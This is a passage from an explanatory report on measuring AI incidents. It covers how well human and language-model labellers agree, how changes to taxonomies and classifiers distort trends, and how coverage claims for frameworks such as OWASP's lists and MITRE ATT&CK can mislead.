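No taxonomy that the AIID hosts covers the whole database. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports 214 incidents with CSET harm labels. Agarwal and Nene counted 759 incidents in the database in September 2024, so CSET had labelled just over a quarter of them at about that time. Unless the labellers chose those incidents at random, the proportions of harm labels among them may not hold for the rest.

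The MIT tracker fills this gap for MIT's own taxonomies, and its language model also assigns each incident an EU AI Act risk tier. The AI Incident Database introduced the tracker as a proof of concept. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* now reports 1,600 classified incidents, close to the whole database. It also warns that nobody has completed a systematic validation, so users should check any trend they find.

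An incident can lack a label because nobody has examined it, because the report has too little information, or because no category fits. *The Agent Incident Registry* separates the last case from the others. Its curators gave at least one OWASP agentic code to 451 of the 487 records and marked the other 36 (7%) as outside the list's scope. Most of those 36 were failures of perception or planning in systems such as self-driving cars.

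Lambros and Wilson also used an out-of-scope label, but only 6,639 of the 7,714 incidents they collected have any usable label. An analyst who converts their counts should report the other 1,075 separately, since those incidents could belong in any category or be out of scope.

### How far classifiers agree

A crosswalk converts the labels in the source data without checking them, so even perfect links will carry labeling errors into the target taxonomy. Several projects have measured how well people and language models agree when labeling AI incidents, with very different results.

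| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Two experts rating severity of harm in 10 incidents | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | The same experts choosing an EU AI Act risk tier | Weighted kappa 0.56 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | A language model and a person, 100 incidents, all labels | Kappa 0.92 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Two language models choosing an MIT subdomain | Kappa 0.88 to 0.90 |
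| Lambros and Wilson | Human checks of labels from three language models | 13% to 93% correct, depending on the category |

(Weighted kappa treats a near miss on an ordered scale, such as 2 instead of 3, as less serious than a large disagreement.)

In MIT's pilot, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research labelled the same reports and then resolved their differences. The team compared eight language models' labels with the agreed ones. On severity, causes and the seven domains, several models matched the agreed labels at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. For severity this is a low standard, because the reviewers' agreement was only 0.31.

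The pilot is too small to rank the models. If a model matches the experts on eight of ten incidents, its true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. The clearest weakness was the EU risk tiers, where four of the eight models did worse than chance. The team rewrote the instructions to fix this, and Claude Opus 4.6 then reached the experts' level on all five taxonomies. But the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them, so the result probably overstates how well the model would do on other incidents. The team plans a larger study and will set aside some human-reviewed incidents for checking later versions.

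Allmendinger and colleagues report much better figures, using newer models and a written codebook. Their second model independently coded only a fixed 10% sample of the incidents. Both models are from Anthropic's Claude family and may share some mistakes, which agreement between them wouldn't reveal. Agreement was also lower on some labels, falling to between 0.66 and 0.84 on which organisation had deployed the system.

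Lambros and Wilson's results are the most useful for conversion because they give a figure for each category. When their three models labelled an incident as prompt injection, the label was right 93% of the time. Labels of vector and embedding weaknesses were right only 13% of the time, mostly because the models confused these incidents with data and model poisoning. Labels of hidden context exposure were right 31% of the time for a similar reason, since attackers often expose a system's hidden instructions to write a better prompt injection.

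An analyst can correct a count if both kinds of error are known:

estimated true count = labelled count × precision ÷ recall

Precision and recall are defined as for matching programs, but here they apply to incident labels instead of links. If the models put 100 incidents in a category with a precision of 0.13, 13 belong there. If the models also found half of the real cases (a recall of 0.50), the estimated true count is 26. Lambros and Wilson use a statistical model that makes this kind of correction and includes the correction's uncertainty in the result. For some categories, the plausible ranks span ten or more places out of 20.

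They checked precision only on data from software vulnerability databases, so the rates may not apply to news reports about harm. They also tried their method on 46 incidents that another OWASP group collected and labelled, and reproduced only 26% of the labels. The sample is small, but this result is a good reason to measure accuracy again when the source of the incidents changes.

*The Agent Incident Registry* gives no agreement figure, although a second person reviewed every record. The reviewer could see the existing labels, so the two judgments weren't independent. The curators rightly describe the review as a check for mistakes and omissions. They also advise against using the OWASP codes to estimate how common each problem is, partly because written rules supplied all the codes for 175 records.

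### When a taxonomy changes

MIT's domain taxonomy has 24 subdomains, but the AI Incident Database still describes a version with 23. Anyone labeling incidents with the older version couldn't have used the subdomain added since. A chart that combined old and new labels would show that subdomain starting at zero, and readers might mistake its first incidents for a new kind of harm.

Matching categories by code can cause a worse error. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker timeline shows that the share of incidents under "4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation" rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The main repository site now uses 4.3 for cyberattacks and weapons, so anyone who joined the two by code would report a rise in fraud as a rise in cyberattacks. The tracker's pages also differ on whether its severity scale has 10 or 13 categories of harm, so users need to save the column names with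 the data.

In 2025, OWASP replaced "Overreliance" with "Misinformation" in its LLM list, and part of the old meaning now appears in its agentic list under "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". *The Agent Incident Registry* uses that category when a person relies too much on an agent's deceptive or incorrect output and takes the consequential action. Galdon Clavell and colleagues place overreliance in a category for risks in the relationship between people and AI that they still class as "emerging" and haven't made public.

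If a series of "Overreliance" incident counts were continued under "Misinformation", it would cover a different set of incidents. The Air Canada case fits both categories. A false answer that nobody believed fits only "Misinformation", and insecure code that a programmer didn't review may fit only "Overreliance". A rise after 2025 could come entirely from adding the false answers, and a fall from leaving out the unreviewed code.

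Version 3.0.0 of the Eticas taxonomy broadened "pii-leakage", which covered leaks of personal data, and renamed it "sensitive-information-leakage". Eticas redirects the old identifier to the new one, as it does for 33 retired entries. The redirect helps anyone following an old link, but it doesn't show that the category grew.

Suppose an auditor finds 40 leaks of personal data in each of two years, and also finds 15 leaks of other confidential information in the second year. If the auditor adopts the new version that year and software follows the redirect, the series will rise from 40 to 55, even though the number of personal data leaks hasn't changed. The auditor may not have counted the other kind before. Recording the link as a broad match would warn users about this. Galdon Clavell and colleagues avoid the problem in their published test of GPT-4 by stating that it used version 2.0.0.

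New categories can also account for a large share of a dataset. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, 40% of the labels belong to subcategories that the paper added to an existing scheme. Under the original scheme, an analyst would have had to omit those actions or force them into categories that didn't fit.

### When the classifier changes

A count can jump even if the taxonomy stays the same, because a new model may label incidents more accurately. Suppose 100 incidents in a database involve fraud. The old model correctly labels 60 of them as fraud and wrongly labels 10 others, for a total of 70. A better model correctly labels 90 and also wrongly labels 10 others, for a total of 100, which is 43% higher.

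AIM changed its classifier in November 2024. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the earlier system, a smaller language model that read the sentence mentioning an incident and the two after it. Its F-measure was 0.90 for recognising incidents but only 0.57 for identifying the type of harm. The monitor now uses larger models that read whole articles. It also follows the OECD's definitions of incidents and hazards, while the earlier system used a looser definition that included a system not performing as expected.

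The OECD is relabelling its older records with the new method. Until it finishes, a chart covering dates before and after November 2024 may combine records labelled by two classifiers under two definitions. A researcher who downloaded the older records before the relabelling and the newer ones afterwards would permanently have this mix in their dataset, and would get different results from someone who downloaded everything today.

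MIT similarly plans to reclassify every AIID incident in its tracker with a newer model and revised instructions. The tracker still used Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2026. Reclassifying everything removes the break from the series and is the right choice for a database of this size. It also changes past figures, so a trend that someone has already cited may disappear. Publishing the old labels next to the new ones would let readers see why.

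Average accuracy doesn't show which way errors will move the counts. In MIT's pilot, 43% of the models' errors on the EU risk tiers were too high and 57% were too low, so they partly cancelled out. Another model with the same accuracy could make nearly all its errors in one direction and shift the counts much more. Repeated runs of the same model can also give different answers. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 69%. An analyst should therefore run a less consistent model several times before treating a small change as real.

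Shares need extra care because a change in one category's count changes every other category's share. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts AIM's reports into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining share of coverage while others are losing it. If a theme has 50 of 100 incidents in one year and 75 of 300 in the next, its share falls from 50% to 25% even though its count rises. A classifier that became better at recognising deepfakes would also reduce the share of every other theme.

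### A protocol for changing the scheme

The same procedure works for a new taxonomy, a new edition or a new classifier:

1. **Freeze the versions.** Save a dated copy of the records. Note the edition of each taxonomy, the rules for grouping reports and choosing labels, the exact model and its instructions.
2. **Choose an overlap.** Select incidents to classify under both schemes. Include some from every old category and some that the old scheme left out.
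3. **Classify the overlap twice.** Coders working with one scheme shouldn't see the labels from the other.
4. **Publish the full table of moves.** Show how many incidents went from each old category to each new one.
5. **Mark the break.** Show on every chart where the scheme changed.

The AIID is small enough that every incident could be classified under both taxonomies. At five minutes each, one person could classify 1,600 incidents in about 133 hours. A language model could do it much faster, with people checking a random sample from each category. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used a language model to classify AIID incidents under both MIT's taxonomy and one from Google DeepMind. It ran each classification three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice. This removes some random errors, but a model that misapplies a definition will probably do so every time.

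For a larger database, the analyst will need to take a sample. If 70% of a category moves to one target, a sample of 50 gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, 200 gives 6 and 800 gives 3. These sample sizes are per source category, so a sample of 200 spread across 24 subdomains would leave about eight incidents in each. It makes sense to sample more heavily from categories that split than from those that obviously stay the same, but the analyst then has to weight the results by each category's actual size.

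The table of moves below extends the earlier example to 200 invented incidents, 50 of which were outside the old scheme.

| Old category | B1 | B2 | B3 | Out of scope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| A2 | 46 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 50 |
| Out of scope | 0 | 8 | 0 | 42 | 50 |
| Total | 116 | 28 | 10 | 46 | 200 |

The crosswalk mapped all of A2 to B1, but four of A2's incidents fit nowhere in the new scheme. Eight of the 28 incidents in B2 came from outside the old scheme, so no conversion of A1 and A2 could have found them. A list of totals or comparability ratios would show neither of these facts. An analyst with new data can also use the table in reverse, to see that 20 of B2's 28 incidents, or 71%, would previously have been in A1. If incidents can have several labels, the publisher should also release the labels for each incident, because a table like this can't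 show combinations of labels.

A chart should show the old and new series as separate lines, with both plotted for the period where they overlap. If readers need a single line, the analyst can convert the old counts with the table and shade their uncertainty range. Joining the two series without adjustment could lead readers to mistake an effect of the new scheme for a change in incidents.

The overlap will also need repeating, because the 70/20/10 split can go out of date, as a comparability ratio can. Classifying a fresh sample under both schemes each year would show whether the split has changed. A fixed set of human-reviewed incidents, like the one MIT plans to keep, would instead show whether a new model gives different totals for the same incidents.

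## Judging a claim of coverage

A coverage claim counts categories rather than incidents, so a company can make one without examining any incident records. Readers usually see only the final percentage. If a company advertises that its framework "covers 80% of the risks in taxonomy X", the count may be correct even if the framework deals with few of those risks.

### One crosswalk, five percentages

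Taxonomy X, an invented example, has ten top categories with four subcategories each. Each of the 1,000 incidents in a database has one subcategory label. The company's crosswalk links its framework to nine subcategories in eight of the top categories.

| What the company counts | Result | Question the figure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Top categories with any link | 8 of 10 (80%) | How many broad subjects does the framework deal with at all? |
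| Subcategories with any link | 9 of 40 (22.5%) | How many specific risks does it deal with at least partly? |
| Subcategories with a link that is exact or covers the whole subcategory | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | How many specific risks does it include completely? |
| Incidents in the nine linked subcategories | 650 of 1,000 (65%) | What share of past incidents could the framework include at most? |
| Incidents in the five completely covered subcategories | 410 of 1,000 (41%) | What share does it include at least? |

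The 80% comes from counting a top category as covered if any one of its four subcategories has a link. Under that rule, a framework with links to only 8 subcategories could score the same as one with links to 32. Readers who care about specific risks need the figure at the lowest level of the taxonomy.

Four of the nine links match only part of a subcategory. For example, a rule about personal data would match only part of a subcategory on confidential information. The company can tell these links from the other five only if its crosswalk records the type of each link.

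The strict measure, which gives 12.5%, is also flawed because vague categories raise the score. A framework with the single category "harm from AI" would contain all 40 subcategories and score 100%, but it wouldn't help anyone decide what to check. Readers can therefore judge a coverage claim better if they also check how many subcategories depend on the same framework category.

Weighted by incidents, the framework's coverage is between 41% and 65%, because it includes all 410 incidents in the completely covered subcategories and an unknown number of the 240 in the partly covered ones. Reading a sample of the 240 would narrow the range. Both figures are much higher than 12.5% because this framework happens to cover common problems. Covering common problems matters to an insurer who expects next year's claims to resemble last year's. But a risk that has never caused an incident gets no weight,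 however severe it might be, and news-based databases give extra weight to whatever journalists cover.

### Naming, testing and reducing a risk

A link shows at most that a framework names a risk or has a control on the same subject. An advertisement that says "covers misinformation" could mean that the risk has been named, tested for or reduced. Suppose an airline worries that its chatbot will invent refund rules. A framework that lists false answers has named the risk. A vendor that asks the chatbot 200 questions about refunds and finds 16 wrong answers has tested for it. If only 4 answers are wrong after the airline changes the system, there is some evidence that the risk is lower, at least for questions like those.

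Published coverage claims can be hard to interpret. The Art of Service's *OWASP Top 10:2025 vs OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* compares OWASP's list of risks for ordinary web applications with its list for language models. The page calls these risks "controls". Its headline figures are 11 controls mapped, no gaps and 50% coverage, but the summary underneath gives ten analysed, five directly mapped and five gaps. The 50% is the share of web risks that were directly mapped. All five could link to the same language model risk, so the figure doesn't show how much of the language model list has a counterpart.

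The same company, The Art of Service, published an audit of its own links. It found that it had linked access restrictions in eight other frameworks to a criterion in C5, a German cloud security standard. The criterion is titled "Access to cloud customer data", but it requires a provider to notify customers within 72 hours when someone accesses their data. A company could meet this requirement without restricting access. Each of those links would have raised a coverage score, and a check that only counts links would not have found the mistake.

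### The OWASP crosswalk

OWASP says its September 2026 crosswalk can be used to "assess coverage gaps", among other uses. The crosswalk links 51 vulnerabilities from four OWASP lists to 25 frameworks, which include laws, management standards and catalogues of attacks. The meaning of a gap depends on how the links are defined, and the announcement doesn't describe any relation types or grades.

An earlier version, OWASP's *GenAI Security Crosswalk*, included 41 vulnerabilities from three lists. According to its documentation, each mapping file shows which controls in a given framework "address" a given vulnerability. A control could address prompt injection by blocking it, detecting it afterwards, limiting the damage, or requiring someone to write a policy about it. The documentation doesn't define separate relation types for these, though its gap reports include notes on each control, which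 may help.

A table in the documentation shows which of 20 frameworks OWASP has mapped to each of its three lists, and all 60 cells have a tick. A tick indicates only that a mapping exists, so readers can't use the table to find gaps. The number of frameworks also varies within the project. The package description gives 17, the table has 20, and the language model list has 23 mapping files because OWASP also mapped it to resources such as a testing guide and a catalogue of software weaknesses. Anyone reporting a share of "all frameworks" would have to say which total they used.

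The crosswalk has a grading system, but it applies to the user's coverage score, not to the links. In the web app, an organisation selects the frameworks it implements and gets a coverage score. The score is "Self-Assessed" if the organisation has only ticked boxes, "Partially Validated" if it has uploaded some test results, and "Tool-Validated" if it has evidence for at least 20 vulnerabilities. That version has 41 vulnerabilities, so an organisation could reach the top grade with no evidence for 21 of them. Compliance reports are accepted as evidence, and if these include the reports that the crosswalk's own script generates from its mapping data, part of the validation is circular.

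Still, asking for test results is better than ticking boxes, and few coverage tools seem to do it. OWASP also asks people to report privately any problem that could mislead practitioners, and to supply the correct mapping if they know it. It therefore treats a misleading link as potentially harmful.

A link in this crosswalk means that its contributors consider the control relevant to the vulnerability. That is enough to decide which controls to read, but it doesn't show that an organisation with the control has dealt with the vulnerability or, where the framework is a law, met a legal duty. If none of the frameworks an organisation uses has a control linked to a vulnerability, the organisation should investigate, but it may already have a suitable safeguard that those frameworks don't require.

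Other crosswalks give more information about each link. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026) follows NIST IR 8477 and covers OWASP's web application list. One row links "Broken Access Control" to a control on continuous monitoring, with the relation "intersects with" and the number 3, which appears to be a strength score. A reader can see from this that the coverage is incomplete. Secure Controls Framework also marks some entries in its mapping of NIST's generative AI profile as having no relationship to any of its controls, which avoids the ambiguity of the dashes in NIST's ISO/IEC 42005 table.

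A coverage figure also depends on the direction of the mapping. OWASP describes its separate crosswalk between the AIUC-1 standard and its agentic list as bidirectional, so two figures are possible: the share of the ten agentic risks that have an AIUC-1 requirement, and the share of AIUC-1 requirements that relate to any of the ten risks. A standard could easily score 100% on the first and much less on the second, because it also covers topics outside OWASP's list.

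### Gaps that come from the choice of categories

For the MIT AI Risk Repository, Slattery and colleagues counted a framework as covering a subdomain if at least one of the risks they had taken from the framework belonged there. On that measure, the average framework in their preprint covered a third of the 24 subdomains.

This measures breadth and is useful for finding which subjects a document leaves out. It doesn't measure quality, because a single sentence on a risk counts as much as a chapter, and a report only about privacy should score low. The denominator comes from the same documents, so a risk that none of them mentions can't appear as a gap.

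In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) developed their own 15 categories of risk from AI agents at work. They then checked whether each of ten existing classifications had a full match, a partial match or no match for each category.

| Category in the new taxonomy | Full matches among the ten | Reported as absent from |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | 9 | – |
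| Physical risks | 7 | – |
| Erroneous actions | 2 | – |
| Operational failures | 0 | 8 |
| Strategic failures | 0 | 7 |

(A dash means that the paper's discussion of the results gives no figure.)

The paper concludes that existing classifications were not designed for the organisational and operational risks of workplace agents. This is probably right, but the paper's method made it likely to find some such gaps. The researchers had a language model write 8,356 risk scenarios for specific job tasks, and added 233 cases from incidents and a study of agent failures. They started with an existing taxonomy of generative AI risks and created new categories for scenarios that didn't fit it. Categories created because one older taxonomy lacked them will often be missing from other older taxonomies too.

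The comparison also runs in only one direction. The new workplace taxonomy would score 15 out of 15 by definition, and the table can't show which categories the other ten have that the new one lacks. One of the ten is about harms from speech generators, so its lack of a category for strategic business failures is hardly a fault. If the comparison had started from that classification, the workplace taxonomy might have been the one with gaps.

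Splitting or merging categories also changes the result. The new taxonomy has four organisational categories: operational failures, reputational risks, financial losses and strategic failures. An older classification that covers only financial losses would have one match and three gaps. If the researchers had used a single organisational category, the same classification would have one partial match and no gaps. The main text gives no figure for how often people agreed on what counted as a full or partial match.

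The study also tested whether the gaps stopped people from classifying risks. Twenty-six workers sorted 130 risks using the new taxonomy, the generative AI taxonomy and MIT's domain taxonomy, and could answer "no good fit". They found a category for 97.7% of the risks with the new taxonomy, 96.2% with the generative AI taxonomy and 96.9% with MIT's, so the new taxonomy fit only one or two more risks than the older ones.

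The older taxonomies may not have served the workers equally well, however. With MIT's taxonomy, 52% of the answers went into one domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". La Malfa and colleagues reasonably treat this as a sign that the domain is too broad for the task. It has the same problem as a category called "harm from AI", which could hold nearly every risk without helping anyone tell them apart.

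The team behind the MIT repository found the same problem when it classified ways of reducing risk. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2025) sorted 831 mitigations from 13 documents into 23 subcategories. The taxonomy covered 98% of them, after the team had revised the draft in three rounds to fit those left over. "Risk management" was the second-largest subcategory, with 125 mitigations. The team warns that an organisation could do almost anything about AI risk and claim to be doing risk management.

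The MIT AI Risk Initiative is considering splitting that subcategory. If it were split into three equal parts, each would have about 42 mitigations, fewer than the 44 in "Risk Disclosure", which currently ranks fifth. A reader of the rankings would then think that the same documents paid much less attention to managing risk. The Initiative acknowledges that its category boundaries influence these frequencies, and that frequency doesn't show importance. It also found that many of the mitigations don't specify which risk they are for, so anyone counting the risks that such a list covers must first guess what those mitigations are meant to do.

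### What happened with ATT&CK

Cybersecurity companies have advertised their coverage of MITRE's ATT&CK for years, so there is better evidence on what such figures mean. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined three commercial products that watch computers for signs of an attack. The products search for suspicious activity with detection rules, and analysts label each rule with the ATT&CK techniques it is meant to detect. The study used 2,251 rules from October 2022 and a version of ATT&CK with 14 tactics and 191 techniques.

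| What counts as covered | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tactic with at least one rule | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| A technique with at least one rule | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| A technique with at least one rule that the vendor rates high-risk | No risk scores | 25% | 26% |

The pattern resembles the invented example, since Splunk could truthfully claim 100%, 52% or 25% coverage. The lowest figure is arguably the most relevant to a security team, because analysts are likely to deal with high-risk alerts first and may never reach the others. A technique counts as covered if it has one rule, even though attackers can carry it out in many ways. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, while about a tenth of all techniques had only one rule in each product.

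None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. The researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these and concluded that many are unsuitable for this kind of product. Some happen outside the systems the product monitors. For example, an attacker might read a company's social media pages. For others, any rule would produce too many false alarms. A vendor aiming for 100% coverage could therefore make its product worse by adding bad rules.

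That is a good argument for leaving some techniques out of the denominator, but the choice has a large effect. Dividing Carbon Black's 105 covered techniques by the 138 that at least one of the three products detects would raise its coverage from 55% to 76% without any new rules.

The products also labelled similar behaviour differently. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as particular malware or attacker groups, named in the rules of at least two products. The products agreed on 37 of the 296 technique labels for these threats (12.5%). For 19 of the threats, no two products shared any label. Some of this disagreement is legitimate because one attacker group may do many things, and each product may detect a different part of its activity.

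Elastic and Splunk have nearly identical rules for detecting unusual uses of nslookup, a standard tool for looking up internet addresses. Elastic labels this activity as a way of controlling a compromised computer, while Splunk labels it as a way of stealing data. Both labels are reasonable, but each product gets credit for a different technique. A customer who bought both would appear to have gained coverage while detecting almost the same activity.

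MITRE staff told the researchers that such differences may not be a problem, and one saw the variety as a good thing. That view makes sense when a label helps an analyst think about an alert, but less so when a buyer adds up the labels. A company that assesses cyber risk reported that its customers relied on advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure". In its guidance, MITRE warns users against treating the techniques as a bingo card.

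The products have surely changed since 2022, so the percentages are no guide to what they detect today. The causes of the problem probably apply to AI too. For example, a vendor that tests an AI system with one malicious prompt could claim to cover prompt injection.

### Using coverage tables to find omissions

Coverage tables are still worth making, because someone can investigate why a cell is empty. The researchers found a likely reason for 51 of the 53 missing ATT&CK techniques. The other two, which involve attackers collecting information from browsers and from a network's policy settings, should leave traces that the products can detect. A vendor could start with those two, which would have been much harder to notice without a list of all 191 techniques.

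The workplace study is useful in the same way. A company that uses one of the ten older classifications can look at the categories missing from it and ask whether an AI agent could halt the company's operations. That question is useful even if the company doesn't accept the new taxonomy or the percentage of gaps.

For this purpose a generous definition of a link is a disadvantage, since every weak link hides a possible omission. The incentives in marketing run the other way, because weak links raise the score. NIST deals with this on its crosswalk page by stating that a listed crosswalk doesn't imply that either document comprehensively covers the other. A company that wants to make a stronger claim should state:

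- the taxonomy, its edition, the level it counted and the number of categories at that level, including any it left out and why
- which document's categories form the denominator
- which relation types count as coverage, with separate figures for complete and partial links
- whether it has named the risks, tested for them or reduced them, with the results of any tests
- who judged the links, and how often they agreed before discussing them
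- which categories have no link, and whether anyone looked for one
- for a figure weighted by incidents, the database, the dates and the number of incidents without a label
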